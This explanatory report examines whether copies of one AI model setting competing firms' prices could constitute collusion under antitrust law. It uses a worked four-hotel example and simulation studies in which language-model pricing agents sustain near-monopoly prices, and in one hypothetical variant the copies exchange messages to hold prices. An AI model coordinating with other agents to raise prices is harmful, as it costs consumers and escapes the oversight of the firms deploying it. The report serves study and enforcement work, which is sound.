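# Whether Coordination Among Copies of One AI Model Could Count as Legal Collusion

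## The line between agreement and parallel conduct, and a sample case

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rival firms to agree on prices. It lets them watch one another, and it mostly tolerates rivals all charging the same high price if they have not agreed to do so. Judges developed this distinction for firms whose managers set prices. Rival firms can now have the same AI system set their prices, which may then rise together without any manager proposing, agreeing to or even noticing the increase. Whether the firms have broken the law depends mainly on whether a court can find an agreement among them.

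A *model* is a trained AI system, such as a large language model, that many firms can use at once. A *copy* is one separately running instance of a model, with its own instructions and data. Two firms that subscribe to the same model run two copies, which share the same training but have no access to each other's instructions or records unless someone connects them. A *pricing agent* is a copy that a firm has set up to recommend or set its prices. The *vendor* is the company that supplies the model or a pricing product built on it.

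Firms have begun to use language models to recommend prices. *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods and the largest in China. A seller uploads photographs and a description. The system finds similar items listed in the previous 90 days, passes their descriptions and prices to a language model, and suggests a price that the seller can accept with one click. It serves millions of individual sellers a day. Individuals selling used belongings are unlikely to form a cartel, but the system shows one model advising sellers of competing goods on a very large scale.

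*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the larger businesses that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. In the hotel trade, the software company Lighthouse announced a "Revenue Agent" for the first quarter of 2026. Lighthouse described it as scanning market data around the clock and recommending actions to hotel staff, while agents that carry out pricing decisions themselves were still in development. A firm can also use AI to set prices without a specialist product. *How to Use Generative AI for Pricing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains how a manager can describe the product, its costs and the market to a chatbot and ask for a price. One retailer got a damagingly low figure at first, and a usable one after adding its target margins and competitive benchmarks to the request.

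It is hard to say how common this is, because firms seldom disclose it. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) counts job advertisements instead and finds that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing, a category that also includes older kinds of algorithm. In the survey behind McKinsey's *B2B pricing*, only about 5 to 10 percent of pricing organizations had fully scaled AI agents for any task, though another 40 to 60 percent said they were scaling them.

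### What the statutes prohibit

The U.S. Congress enacted the *Sherman Act* in 1890. Section 1 makes illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that is "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States" or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual.

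Page (2017) explains in *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* that courts read "contract", "combination" and "conspiracy" together as a single requirement, an *agreement*. An agreement here is a joint commitment among the firms, and it needs no signature or particular words. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, defines price fixing in *Price fixing* as an agreement among competitors "written, verbal, or inferred from conduct". A plaintiff may prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence.

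The European counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2020, consolidated version). It prohibits "all agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices", an undertaking being roughly a business. The conduct must be capable of affecting trade between member states and must have as its "object or effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition". The article's list of examples begins with arrangements that "directly or indirectly fix purchase or selling prices". A prohibited agreement is void. Paragraph 3 exempts an arrangement that improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, provided that it passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restricts the firms no more than necessary, and does not let them eliminate competition in a substantial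 part of the market. The wording of Section 1 has no equivalent to "concerted practices", which covers knowing cooperation short of an agreement.

Neither provision prohibits high prices as such. Each requires firms to have done something together.

### Two petrol stations

Lawyers and economists usually explain the distinction with two petrol stations that face each other across a road. If one owner phones the other to propose that both charge ten cents more from Monday, and the other agrees, that is price fixing. American courts apply the *per se rule* to price fixing, which means they condemn the agreement without asking how it affected the market. The owners may argue that they never agreed, but the FTC warns that once a plain agreement is proved, they cannot defend it by showing that the new price was reasonable or that the deal ended a ruinous price war.

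Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*, in which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. If the two owners had agreed to share a delivery tanker, a court would ask how much that saved and whether they still competed for customers. A court applies either rule only after it has found an agreement, no matter how high the price is.

If the two owners never telephone each other, one may still raise the price on the sign and the other may see it and follow. The Ohio Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this sequence and says that it is not punishable on its own. It is *parallel conduct*, which means similar behaviour by rivals who each decide separately, even while watching one another. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described the owner's reasoning at a conference as a tit-for-tat rule, in which each station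 keeps its price high as long as the other does and cuts when the other cuts (MLex, 2026). If such expectations hold prices above the competitive level, economists call the result *tacit collusion*. Despite the name, American law permits it. In Page's summary, it is legal "no matter how much it restricts output and raises prices", chiefly because courts cannot see what order would stop it. *Agentic AI*, the law firm Linklaters' guidance on AI agents (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026), makes the same point about purely parallel conduct.

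The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a real dispute over petrol stations in *White v. R.M. Packer Co., Inc.* (2011). Residents of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, sued the operators of four of its nine stations. Over five years, the four had charged an average of 56 cents a gallon more than stations on nearby Cape Cod, and shipping costs explained only 21 cents of that. The stations won without a trial, even though they accepted, for the purposes of the motion that decided the case, that their prices had moved in parallel.

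The judges explained how the stations could have kept prices up without any contact. Every station posts its price by the road. If one cuts its price, the others can match it before many drivers have changed their habits, so the cut gains little and everyone's margin shrinks. Raising the price carries little risk, since a station that nobody follows can lower it again within hours. New competition was unlikely, because the island's planning commission had refused every petition for a new station since 1997. Each owner could work this out alone. The residents had shown why high prices lasted, but the judges held that this did not show whether the owners had agreed on them.

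Parallel conduct can still help prove an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), which the First Circuit discusses, a dominant cinema company wrote to eight film distributors demanding the same restrictions from each. The letter named all eight as recipients, each stood to lose business unless the rest went along, and all eight complied. The Supreme Court found an agreement among the distributors even though they had never communicated directly. Lawyers call this a *tacit agreement*, and the line between it and tacit collusion is unclear. One federal trial judge, whom Page quotes, thought the Supreme Court was mistaken when it later wrote that Section 1 reaches agreements "tacit or express", because a tacit agreement in a market with few sellers is just parallel conduct. The First Circuit disagreed and distinguished tacit agreement from parallel conduct. Page also distinguishes them, but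 concedes that the meaning of "agreement" is still uncertain after 125 years of litigation.

In American courts, a plaintiff who shows parallel prices must also show *plus factors*, which are further facts that let the court infer an agreement. To reach trial, the plaintiff needs evidence that, taken as a whole, tends to exclude the possibility that the rivals acted independently. Facts that only show that a market is suited to parallel pricing, such as few sellers and visible prices, carry little weight because they are also present when parallel pricing is lawful.

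### Four hotels

An experiment in Lee (2026), *Who Leads and Who Collects*, illustrates the same problem with numbers. Four language-model agents set prices for four competing firms, and some of the models kept prices close to the level a monopolist would choose. In this example, the firms are four hypothetical hotels in one town, and their prices in dollars are Lee's prices multiplied by 100.

A room costs each hotel $100 a night to provide. Every night the hotels post their prices at the same moment, and each potential guest picks one of the four or stays away. Lee takes the demand formula from earlier work on pricing algorithms. In dollars, the share of potential guests who choose hotel *i* is

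e^((200 − pᵢ)/25) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^((200 − p)/25) over all four hotels)

where p is a hotel's price, 200 reflects the quality of the rooms, 25 reflects how different the hotels are in guests' eyes, and the 1 stands for the option of staying away. A hotel that raises its price loses some guests to its rivals and some to the sofa at home.

The *competitive price* is $133. When all four hotels charge it, none can earn more by changing its own price for that night alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The *monopoly price*, which a single owner of all four hotels would choose, is $205. With 1,000 potential guests a night, including those who end up booking nowhere, each hotel makes a profit of about $8,150 at the competitive price and about $20,100 at the monopoly price.

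| Prices tonight | Share of guests | Guests who stay away | Profit per potential guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four at $133 | 24.6% each | 1.7% | $8.15 each |
| All four at $205 | 19.1% each | 23.7% | $20.1 each |
| One at $161, three at $205 | 58% for the cheaper hotel, 10% for each rival | 12% | $35.5 for the cheaper hotel, $10.4 for each rival |

The benchmark figures are Lee's, and the last row comes from putting the prices into the demand formula. Lee also uses a *collusion index*, which is the hotels' average profit minus $8.15, divided by the gap between $8.15 and $20.1. The index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits, so an average profit of $14.1 scores about 0.5. It depends only on how much the hotels earn, so it is the same whether they agreed on prices by telephone or just watched each other's websites.

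### Why $205 can last without contact

The last row of the table shows why one might expect high prices to collapse. While its rivals charge $205, a hotel can earn more by charging less. Lee calculates that a cut to $150 would earn the hotel about $34 and reduce each rival's earnings to about $8. The most profitable cut, to about $161, would earn it about $35.5. If the hotels competed for only one night, each would have good reason to undercut the others.

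But the hotels compete every night, and the other three will have seen the $161 price. Suppose they respond by permanently charging $133 from the next night. The threat is believable because once the others charge $133, no hotel can gain by charging anything else. The undercutter then earns $35.5 on the first night and $8.15 every night after that, instead of the $20.1 a night it would have earned by holding its price.

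Which is better depends on how much the hotel cares about later profits. Let *w* be the weight it puts on a dollar of profit tomorrow compared with a dollar tonight, so that a dollar the night after counts for *w* times *w*, and so on. Holding at $205 is then worth 20.1 ÷ (1 − *w*) in total, and undercutting is worth 35.5 + 8.15 × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). Holding pays at least as well when

*w* ≥ (35.5 − 20.1) ÷ (35.5 − 8.15) ≈ 0.56

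This illustration is calculated from Lee's market, and the experiment did not test it. The undercut brings in an extra $15.4 once and loses about $12 on every night that follows. For a hotel that reprices daily, *w* is normally well above 0.56. Even at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents tonight, so *w* falls to 0.56 only if the hotel sees a serious chance that the market will be gone tomorrow.

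The threshold depends on market conditions. If the rivals take two nights to notice the cut, the undercutter collects $35.5 twice and the threshold rises to about 0.75, which is why posted prices mattered so much on Martha's Vineyard. Punishing the cut only briefly also weakens the threat. A single night at $133 before everyone returns to $205 would never deter the cut, because it costs the undercutter less than the $15.4 gained, but two nights are enough if *w* is at least 0.74. With only two hotels and the same demand formula, the threshold would be about 0.39.

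None of these steps requires a message, a meeting or a promise. Each hotel only has to expect that a cut will bring retaliation, and Fish and colleagues found that worry about price wars was one reason their language-model agents didn't cut prices. The arithmetic doesn't show how the hotels reach $205 in the first place. Staying at $133 forever is also stable, as are many prices in between, and human rivals might need a conversation to settle on one. Lee notes that firms should find it easier to arrive at a common price, and to predict how a rival will react to a cut, when their rivals share their decision rule. Four copies of one model come close to sharing one.

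### Four variants

Suppose each of the four hotels gives its pricing to its own copy of one language model. As in Lee's experiment, each copy is told to maximize its hotel's long-run profit and is told nothing about rivals' strategies or about coordinating with them. It receives recent prices at all four hotels and its own hotel's bookings and profits. Within a few weeks, all four hotels charge $205. Whether this is legally collusion depends on facts that the price does not reveal, and the four versions of the case below differ in those facts.

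In **variant A**, each hotel chose the model for its own reasons, and each copy uses only its own hotel's records and publicly available online rates. The copies cannot contact one another. This variant is the closest match to the owner who reads the sign across the road. Posner was describing this kind of case at the conference MLex covered when he said that firms could act quite independently, even with different algorithms, and still arrive at prices that are "effectively" collusive.

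**Variant B** differs from variant A only in what the hotels know and why they chose the model. Each hotel knows that its rivals use the same model, and this is part of why it chose that model. A manager may have read, for example, that copies of the model tend not to undercut each other. No hotel has said anything to another, and the software does exactly what it did in variant A, so any difference in the legal result must come from the managers' knowledge and motives.

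In **variant C** the copies exchange messages. One might tell the others that it will stay at $205 over a holiday weekend if they do, and the other three might accept. This exchange is comparable to the telephone call between two station owners, except that the managers may never have asked for the messages or read them, so it is unclear whose promise it was.

In **variant D** the copies send each other nothing, but the vendor pools confidential data from all four hotels, including bookings for future dates, planned discounts and occupancy, and uses it to shape the price each copy recommends. According to MLex, an adviser to a member of the Federal Trade Commission made a similar distinction at the same conference. He classed tools that give a company an individual solution "not really based on your competitors" as low-risk, and said that antitrust concerns tend to begin with tools that aggregate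 insights across competing firms.

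## Do markets run by one model have higher prices?

In the sample case, all four hotels end up at $205 within a few weeks. Researchers have built simulated markets to test whether language models really behave like this, and in many of them prices rise well above the competitive level. Copies of one model can therefore reach high prices, but not necessarily *because* they are copies. If four hotels with four different models would also have charged $205, then sharing a model didn't cause the high price, and a manager in variant B who chose the model for its effect on prices was wrong about that effect. Testing this requires changing which models the rivals use while keeping everything else the same, and few experiments have done so.

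Most of these researchers call any such price rise "algorithmic collusion", without implying that anyone agreed to anything.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish and colleagues designed the experiment that many later ones build on, and they have kept adding to it, most recently in August 2026. Two agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4, set prices for two rival firms over 300 rounds. The demand formula is the same as for the four hotels, so the results convert directly into room rates. With only two hotels, the competitive price is $147 and the monopoly price is $192.

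Each round, an agent receives both firms' prices from up to 100 previous rounds, along with its own firm's sales and profits. It also receives the notes it wrote in the previous round, because the model otherwise keeps no memory between rounds. The agents cannot exchange messages, and nobody tells them that the rival is a computer program or that it is the same program.

Fish and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated that point and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 markets with each set. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets, but they were much higher with the first, and profits were close to a monopolist's. With the second,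 the average price was $169 and the collusion index works out to about 0.55. The sentence about lower prices gave the model no new information, since agents with either set of instructions always answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

The agents' notes suggest that trying to avoid price wars was one cause of the high prices. Of the 88,419 sentences they wrote as plans, 239 mention a price war, and nearly all of those are about avoiding one. Agents with the first instructions wrote about 60 percent of them. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its price, so Fish and colleagues ran a test that would be impossible with human managers. They rewound each of the 42 markets to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the agent choose its price again. They did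 this for both agents, for rounds 2 to 13, and with three different sentences. The 3,024 new prices were $3.90 higher on average than the originals.

The researchers had to erase the agent's other notes at the same time, which might have affected the price too. But when they erased the notes and inserted sentences that recommended undercutting, prices fell by about $3.80, so the content of the sentences must matter. The effect is still small compared with the $45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

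The agents retaliated only mildly, much less fiercely than in the price wars their notes described. When a rival had charged a dollar less in the previous round, the agent charged about ten cents less on average under the first instructions and about two cents less under the second. Both responses were far milder than the permanent return to $133 in the earlier arithmetic.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price over 21 runs was $179, and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 was less collusive than GPT-4 under the same instructions, but its prices were still well above the competitive level.

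They also report that the result holds when the firms use different agents, but those agents differ only in their instructions, and both run on GPT-4. Both priced above the competitive level, and the agent with the second set of instructions charged less and earned more. Every pricing market in the study uses a single model, so there are no mixed-model markets for comparison.

Other researchers have found high prices with other models. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann (2026) found them in a two-firm market without telling the agents to collude, and the outcome depended partly on whether the simulation was in English or Portuguese. In the two-firm markets of *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 on a similar index and GPT-5 scored 0.56, but every open-source model ended up below the competitive level. Instructions also affected the results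 there. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another, although results varied widely around both figures.

### Same-model markets against mixed ones

Lee, whose market is the source of the four-hotel numbers, made the missing comparison between same-model and mixed markets. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), set their reasoning to the minimum, and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 nights each time. The table gives averages over the last 50 nights. Its final column shows the result expected if a mixed market fell halfway between its members' same-model markets.

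| Models used by the four hotels | Average price | Collusion index | Average index of the members' same-model markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $191 | 0.79 | – |
| Four Gemini | $229 | 0.72 | – |
| Four DeepSeek | $151 | 0.24 | – |
| Four GPT | $262 | −0.15 | – |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $208 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $182 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | $206 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
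| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $156 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | $155 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | $155 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| One of each | $141 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the gain from monopoly pricing, and four copies of Gemini captured 72 percent. Four copies of DeepSeek captured 24 percent, with runs split between prices near the competitive level and considerably higher ones. Four copies of GPT captured none of the gain because they usually priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between $280 and $320, so far above the monopoly price that most guests stayed at home, which left those guests worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

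Mixing models did not lower profits in general. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the index and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect depends on which models are mixed. If four hotels all use Claude, the index is 0.79. If two switch to Gemini, it rises to 0.92, and if they switch to DeepSeek instead, it falls to 0.33.

The best evidence that sharing a model raises prices comes from the market with four different models. Its index was 0.02, and half of its runs ended near the competitive price. But one of the four models was GPT, and prices became stable in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 that didn't. Either the variety of models or the presence of GPT could have lowered prices, and Lee tested no other market with more than two models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Lee found no significant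 effect for any individual mixture on the main statistical test. On a second test, only the four-model market showed a significant effect.

Lee's records of individual prices help explain how rival hotels could arrive at a common high price without talking. On the first night, every Gemini agent charged $300 and every Claude agent charged $250. Prices then came down for about 30 nights and mostly stopped moving. Being copies clearly matters at the start, since four hotels with the same model and instructions can open at the same price without arranging it. This isn't true of every model, because the opening prices of DeepSeek and GPT varied widely from one copy to the next. A shared opening price doesn't always help the hotels. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, they never left $300, where each earned less than half of its competitive profit.

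The copies also did not reliably punish price cuts. After night 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price the next night only 22 percent of the time. Claude agents did so 18 percent of the time. Prices stayed high mainly because the agents had stopped changing them.

A rival with a different model could take advantage of this. In the markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek hotels, the DeepSeek hotels charged about $6 less than the Gemini hotels and earned more, with an index of 0.87 against 0.59. They also earned more than Gemini hotels did in markets where every hotel used Gemini. This complicates variant B, because a manager who knew that the other hotels used Gemini, and who wanted to profit from their high prices, might have done better to choose DeepSeek. The comparison is rough, since Lee did not test one DeepSeek hotel against three Gemini hotels.

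Lee summarizes the other experiment that comes closest, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026). It used two-firm markets in which the firms choose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and compared three same-model pairs (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself) with the three possible pairs of different models. Collusion levels were broadly similar, and the same-model pairs did not collude more strongly.

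In two quite different markets, then, prices can be high even when rivals do not share a model. Whether sharing one raises prices further seems to depend on which model they share and what they would have used otherwise.

### One model, set up in different ways

Firms using the same model can still give it different instructions and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such differences matter in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using two firms and the same demand formula. Their main model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of its size. They told each agent how much weight to put on future profits, the *w* in the earlier arithmetic.

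When Keppo and colleagues set *w* at 0.95 for both copies, the average price was $180, 22 percent above the competitive price of $147. Setting it at zero for both lowered the price to the competitive level. When one copy was patient and the other impatient, the price settled at about $162. The average was about $158 when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices. Differences in patience and in data lowered prices even though both firms used the same model. But replacing one copy with a smaller model from the same family barely changed the price, which was about $178, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

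Fish and colleagues had tried a gentler instruction about patience, telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This barely changed prices, but the agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction still mentioned the future.

Keppo and colleagues explain the effect of data with a small extension of the theory in which a price cut brings permanent retaliation. Suppose the rivals notice a cut only with probability *r*. For the four hotels, holding at $205 then pays at least as well as undercutting when

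*w* ≥ 15.4 ÷ (15.4 + 12 × *r*)

where $15.4 is the one-night gain from the cut and $12 is the loss on each later night if the others retaliate. If they always notice, the threshold is the 0.56 calculated earlier. If they notice half the time, it rises to about 0.72, and if they notice one time in ten, to about 0.93. Hotels that publish their rates online are close to the first case, though private discounts to companies or tour operators would be harder to see.

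These results are less "fragile" with a more capable model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient copies with equal data charged $231. Making one copy impatient lowered the average price to $200, and hiding prices from one copy lowered it to $209, both still above the monopoly price of $192.

In Keppo and colleagues' tests with the DeepSeek model, adding sellers brought prices closer to the competitive level but not down to it. They report prices 36 percent above that level for three sellers, 11 percent for four and 3 percent for five. They calculate all of these from the two-seller competitive price of $147, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the percentages understate the gap. With three sellers, the agents' average price of $200 is exactly the monopoly price. With four, the competitive price is $133, as for the four hotels, and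 the agents' average of $163 is about 23 percent above it. With five, the competitive price is about $131 by the same formula. The five copies never settled on a common price, but the lowest price in the market still averaged $151 at the end of the runs.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, got opposite results from the same model in two set-ups. In their main market, every customer buys from the cheapest seller, so the competitive price is close to cost. In one set-up, the model sees the full record of both firms' prices and names a single price each round. Two copies kept prices high, and consumers received only 15 percent of the gains from trade. In the other set-up, the model sees only a summary of its own firm's results. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it gives a probability for each of 21 possible prices, and the software uses those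 probabilities to draw prices until the next update. Two copies ended up near the competitive price, and consumers received 95 percent of the gains. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

To find out which part of the set-up mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one at a time, in a market with the same kind of demand as the hotels'. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the increase over the competitive price, as did replacing the full record with a summary. The complete second set-up left prices only 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Each version had only five runs, and their results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

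The information that helped to produce high prices is ordinary market data. In all four variants of the hotel case, each copy sees recent prices at all four hotels, which is closer to the high-price set-up. But hiding rivals' prices does not guarantee low prices. In a single run that paired the two approaches, the copy that could not see its rival's price inferred from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and raised its prices as the other copy did.

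Firms that buy the same finished pricing product share its instructions and data format as well as the model, while firms that build their own tools on the same model may have little else in common. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store already offers ready-made pricing assistants, so competing sellers could give the model identical instructions without knowing it.

### A theory in which sharing a model matters

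The model stays the same throughout the experiments, but a vendor may periodically retrain its model on data about how earlier recommendations turned out. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) show how this could push prices up when two sellers use one model. They describe the model with two numbers, its *propensity*, which is its internal leaning toward recommending high prices, and its *output fidelity*, which is how closely its recommendations follow that leaning. Retraining changes the propensity. A later version of the work, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, specifies that the updates depend on performance and combine feedback from the sellers.

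A simplified example of the mechanism has two hotels, each using a copy of the same model. The numbers come from the demand formula, not from Cao and Hu. Each night the model favours either $192 or $147. Its leaning is the probability that it favours $192. Each copy recommends the favoured price with a probability equal to the fidelity, and otherwise recommends the other price. Retraining moves the leaning toward whichever recommendation has earned more.

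If both hotels charge $192, each earns $33.7 per potential guest. If both charge $147, each earns $22.2. If their prices differ, the cheaper hotel earns $36.6 and the other $11.8. A hotel therefore earns more at $147 whatever its rival charges. But the retraining process compares the average results of the two recommendations without holding the rival's price fixed, and those averages depend on how often the copies recommend the same price.

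| Fidelity | Leaning toward $192 | Average profit after recommending $192 | Average profit after recommending $147 | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anything between 0 and 100% | $33.7 | $22.2 | Leaning rises |
| 90% | 50% | $29.8 | $24.8 | Leaning rises |
| 90% | 10% | $22.8 | $23.8 | Leaning falls |
| 50% | Any | $22.8 | $29.4 | Leaning falls |

At 100 percent fidelity, the copies always recommend the same price, so neither hotel ever undercuts the other and the data contain no example of profitable undercutting. The data show only that nights at $192 were more profitable than nights at $147, so retraining strengthens the tendency to recommend $192. At 50 percent, the recommendations match only by chance. The hotel with the lower price often takes guests from the other, so retraining favours the lower price.

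Cao and Hu prove that a critical level of fidelity lies between these extremes. Below it, the market always becomes competitive in the long run. Above it, the market can reach either a competitive or a collusive stable outcome, depending on the model's initial leaning. In the two rows at 90 percent, a model that starts at 50 percent moves toward high prices, while the same model starting at 10 percent moves toward low ones. In the collusive outcome, the model still occasionally recommends a low price, which Cao and Hu note would give the sellers plausible deniability. With perfect fidelity, the model reaches full collusion unless its initial leaning is exactly zero.

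How often a vendor retrains its model matters because each round uses a limited batch of results. With a small batch, a run of lucky nights at $147 could move the model from the collusive path to the competitive one. A vendor that retrains less often to save on computing costs uses larger batches, in which luck averages out. If the model starts on the collusive side, the probability that it stays there approaches 100 percent as the batches grow. The range of starting points from which the outcome is uncertain shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch roughly halves that range.

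Vendors and customers have good reasons to want high fidelity, since a business would normally prefer a pricing tool that gives consistent answers. Cao and Hu argue that settings chosen for reliability can lead to collusion without anyone intending it. The mechanism requires a shared model. If the two hotels in the example used unrelated models, the recommendations would be independent, $147 would earn more on average, and retraining would lower prices at both hotels.

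The theory applies only where a vendor retrains its model on sellers' results, and the experiments do not test that. It cannot explain the high prices that Fish and colleagues found, because they made sure that OpenAI did not train on their agents' queries. Lee's data weakly support the theory. Claude and Gemini, whose copies all opened at identical prices, also earned the most in same-model markets. This could be a coincidence, because there were only four models and no retraining.

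### From simulated markets to real ones

All these results come from simulated markets with two to five sellers. In most of them, the firms have equal and constant costs, demand follows a simple formula, and no new competitor enters. Prices stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and a difference in quality between the firms, but they acknowledge that their market leaves out many real-world complexities. Hotels, for example, have a fixed number of rooms, sell the same night at different prices over several months, and have some guests who come back out of habit. A hotel with empty rooms on the day of arrival has a stronger reason to cut its price than any agent in these experiments.

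In the simulations, an agent's price takes effect at once, whereas a hotel manager might reject a recommended price of $205 or undercut it on purpose. Lee also used the cheapest models available, with almost no reasoning, and expects the ranking of the four models to go out of date. The finding that results vary by model and set-up is more likely to hold than any particular figure.

There is still no field evidence on language-model pricing. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced much public data, and the October 2026 papers by Lee and by Bichler and colleagues also report simulations. Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), whom Fish and colleagues cite, studied AI pricing more broadly and found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted it. This does not show that rivals coordinated, since a firm can also raise its margins by predicting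 demand better.

The best-known field study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), looked at older pricing software at German petrol stations. In Lee's summary, where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination may require similar algorithms. But the study does not compare stations that used the same software with stations that used different software, which is the comparison needed for the four hotels.

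## How to test whether the copies in one market coordinated

Suppose a competition authority is investigating the four hotels. It has found that all four charge $205 and use copies of the same model, and it can demand their records and software. Published experiments can't establish what happened in this town, because some models reached high prices in one run and low prices in the next. But an investigator can restore every copy to an earlier night, change one fact and see what happens, which would be impossible with human managers.

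### Ruling out costs and demand

Prices that move together are weak evidence of coordination, because shared changes in costs or demand can also cause this. If wages and laundry bills rise by $10 a room at every hotel, the competitive price rises from $133 to $143, and four copies that compete hard will all raise their prices by about $10. For demand, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district, which are busier during the week. Every hotel knows what day it is, so all of them can charge more midweek without colluding. They argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices.

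The investigator therefore starts with each hotel's costs, its bookings and a calendar of local events, and checks how much of the shared movement in prices these explain. The investigator then estimates the competitive price, which requires knowing how many guests a hotel loses when it charges more. The sample case includes a formula for this loss, but a real investigator would have to estimate one from nights when the hotels' prices differed, and could get it wrong.

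It helps to work out how wrong the estimate would have to be for $205 to be the competitive price. If guests see bigger differences between the hotels than the sample formula assumes, so that its 25 should be 40, the competitive price is $152, still far below $205. To reach $205, that number would have to be about 84, or a room would have to cost each hotel about $174 a night instead of $100. An investigator who can rule out errors that large has shown that the price is above the competitive level, but has not shown why.

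The investigator should compare both prices and profits with the benchmarks, because profits alone can mislead. In Lee's all-GPT markets, profits were below the competitive level only because prices were far too high.

### Replaying the market

A language model keeps no memory between rounds, so in the set-up that Fish and colleagues used, the agent differed from one round to another only in the text it received. An investigator who has that text, the exact model version and its settings can restart a similar pricing agent from any round on record.

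In the basic test, the investigator starts from a night when all four hotels charged $205, lowers one hotel's price to $161, and lets the other three copies choose their next prices. Those copies must also see the effect on their bookings, which the investigator calculates from the demand estimate. In the sample case, each rival's share of potential guests falls from 19 percent to 10 percent. The investigator then runs the same nights without the cut, and repeats both versions many times because a model's answers vary by chance.

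The town's real history can't replace those repetitions, however many nights it covers, because it is a single run. In Lee's markets, profits changed so little within a run that 50 nights from one run counted as far fewer than 50 independent observations. Separate runs of the same market could also end at very different prices.

Other hotels may lower their prices after the cut without retaliating. Suppose one hotel charges $161 and two stay at $205. Under the demand formula, the fourth hotel earns the most that night by charging $150, about $25 per potential guest, so a hotel that moves to $150 may simply be competing. At $133 it would earn only about $22. It might accept the lower profit to discourage further cuts, or it might expect the other two hotels to cut their prices as well. The following nights help to separate these explanations. If the rivals price below the level that maximizes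 their own nightly profit and then return to $205 together, they are behaving as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. Lee describes punishment followed by a return to the high price as the signature of tacit collusion, and earlier researchers found this pattern in older pricing algorithms. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 agents retaliated mildly for several rounds, with diminishing strength, and responded to price increases in the same way.

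If the other three stay at $205, that doesn't rule out coordination. Lee's Gemini and Claude agents seldom responded to price cuts once prices had settled, but they responded to about half of the cuts in the first 30 nights. The investigator should therefore repeat the test from early nights, when the copies may still have been learning how the others would respond to a cut. If they don't respond to cuts at any stage, inertia explains the high price better than the threat of retaliation does.

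Changing the opening prices can also test for inertia. In one run by Keppo and colleagues, two identical copies opened at $500 and $180 and settled within a dollar of each other, at just under $180. All ten of their runs with that set-up settled, after 195 rounds on average. If the four hotels return to about $205 from many different starting points, something in how the copies respond to one another is causing it. If they stay wherever they start, as four Gemini hotels sometimes did at $300, the opening price explains the result.

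The same method can isolate the effect of a communication channel. In variant C, the investigator blocks the copies' messages and reruns the market. In variant D, each copy receives only its own hotel's records and public rates. A fall in prices in either variant would suggest that the messages or the pooled data were helping to keep prices up.

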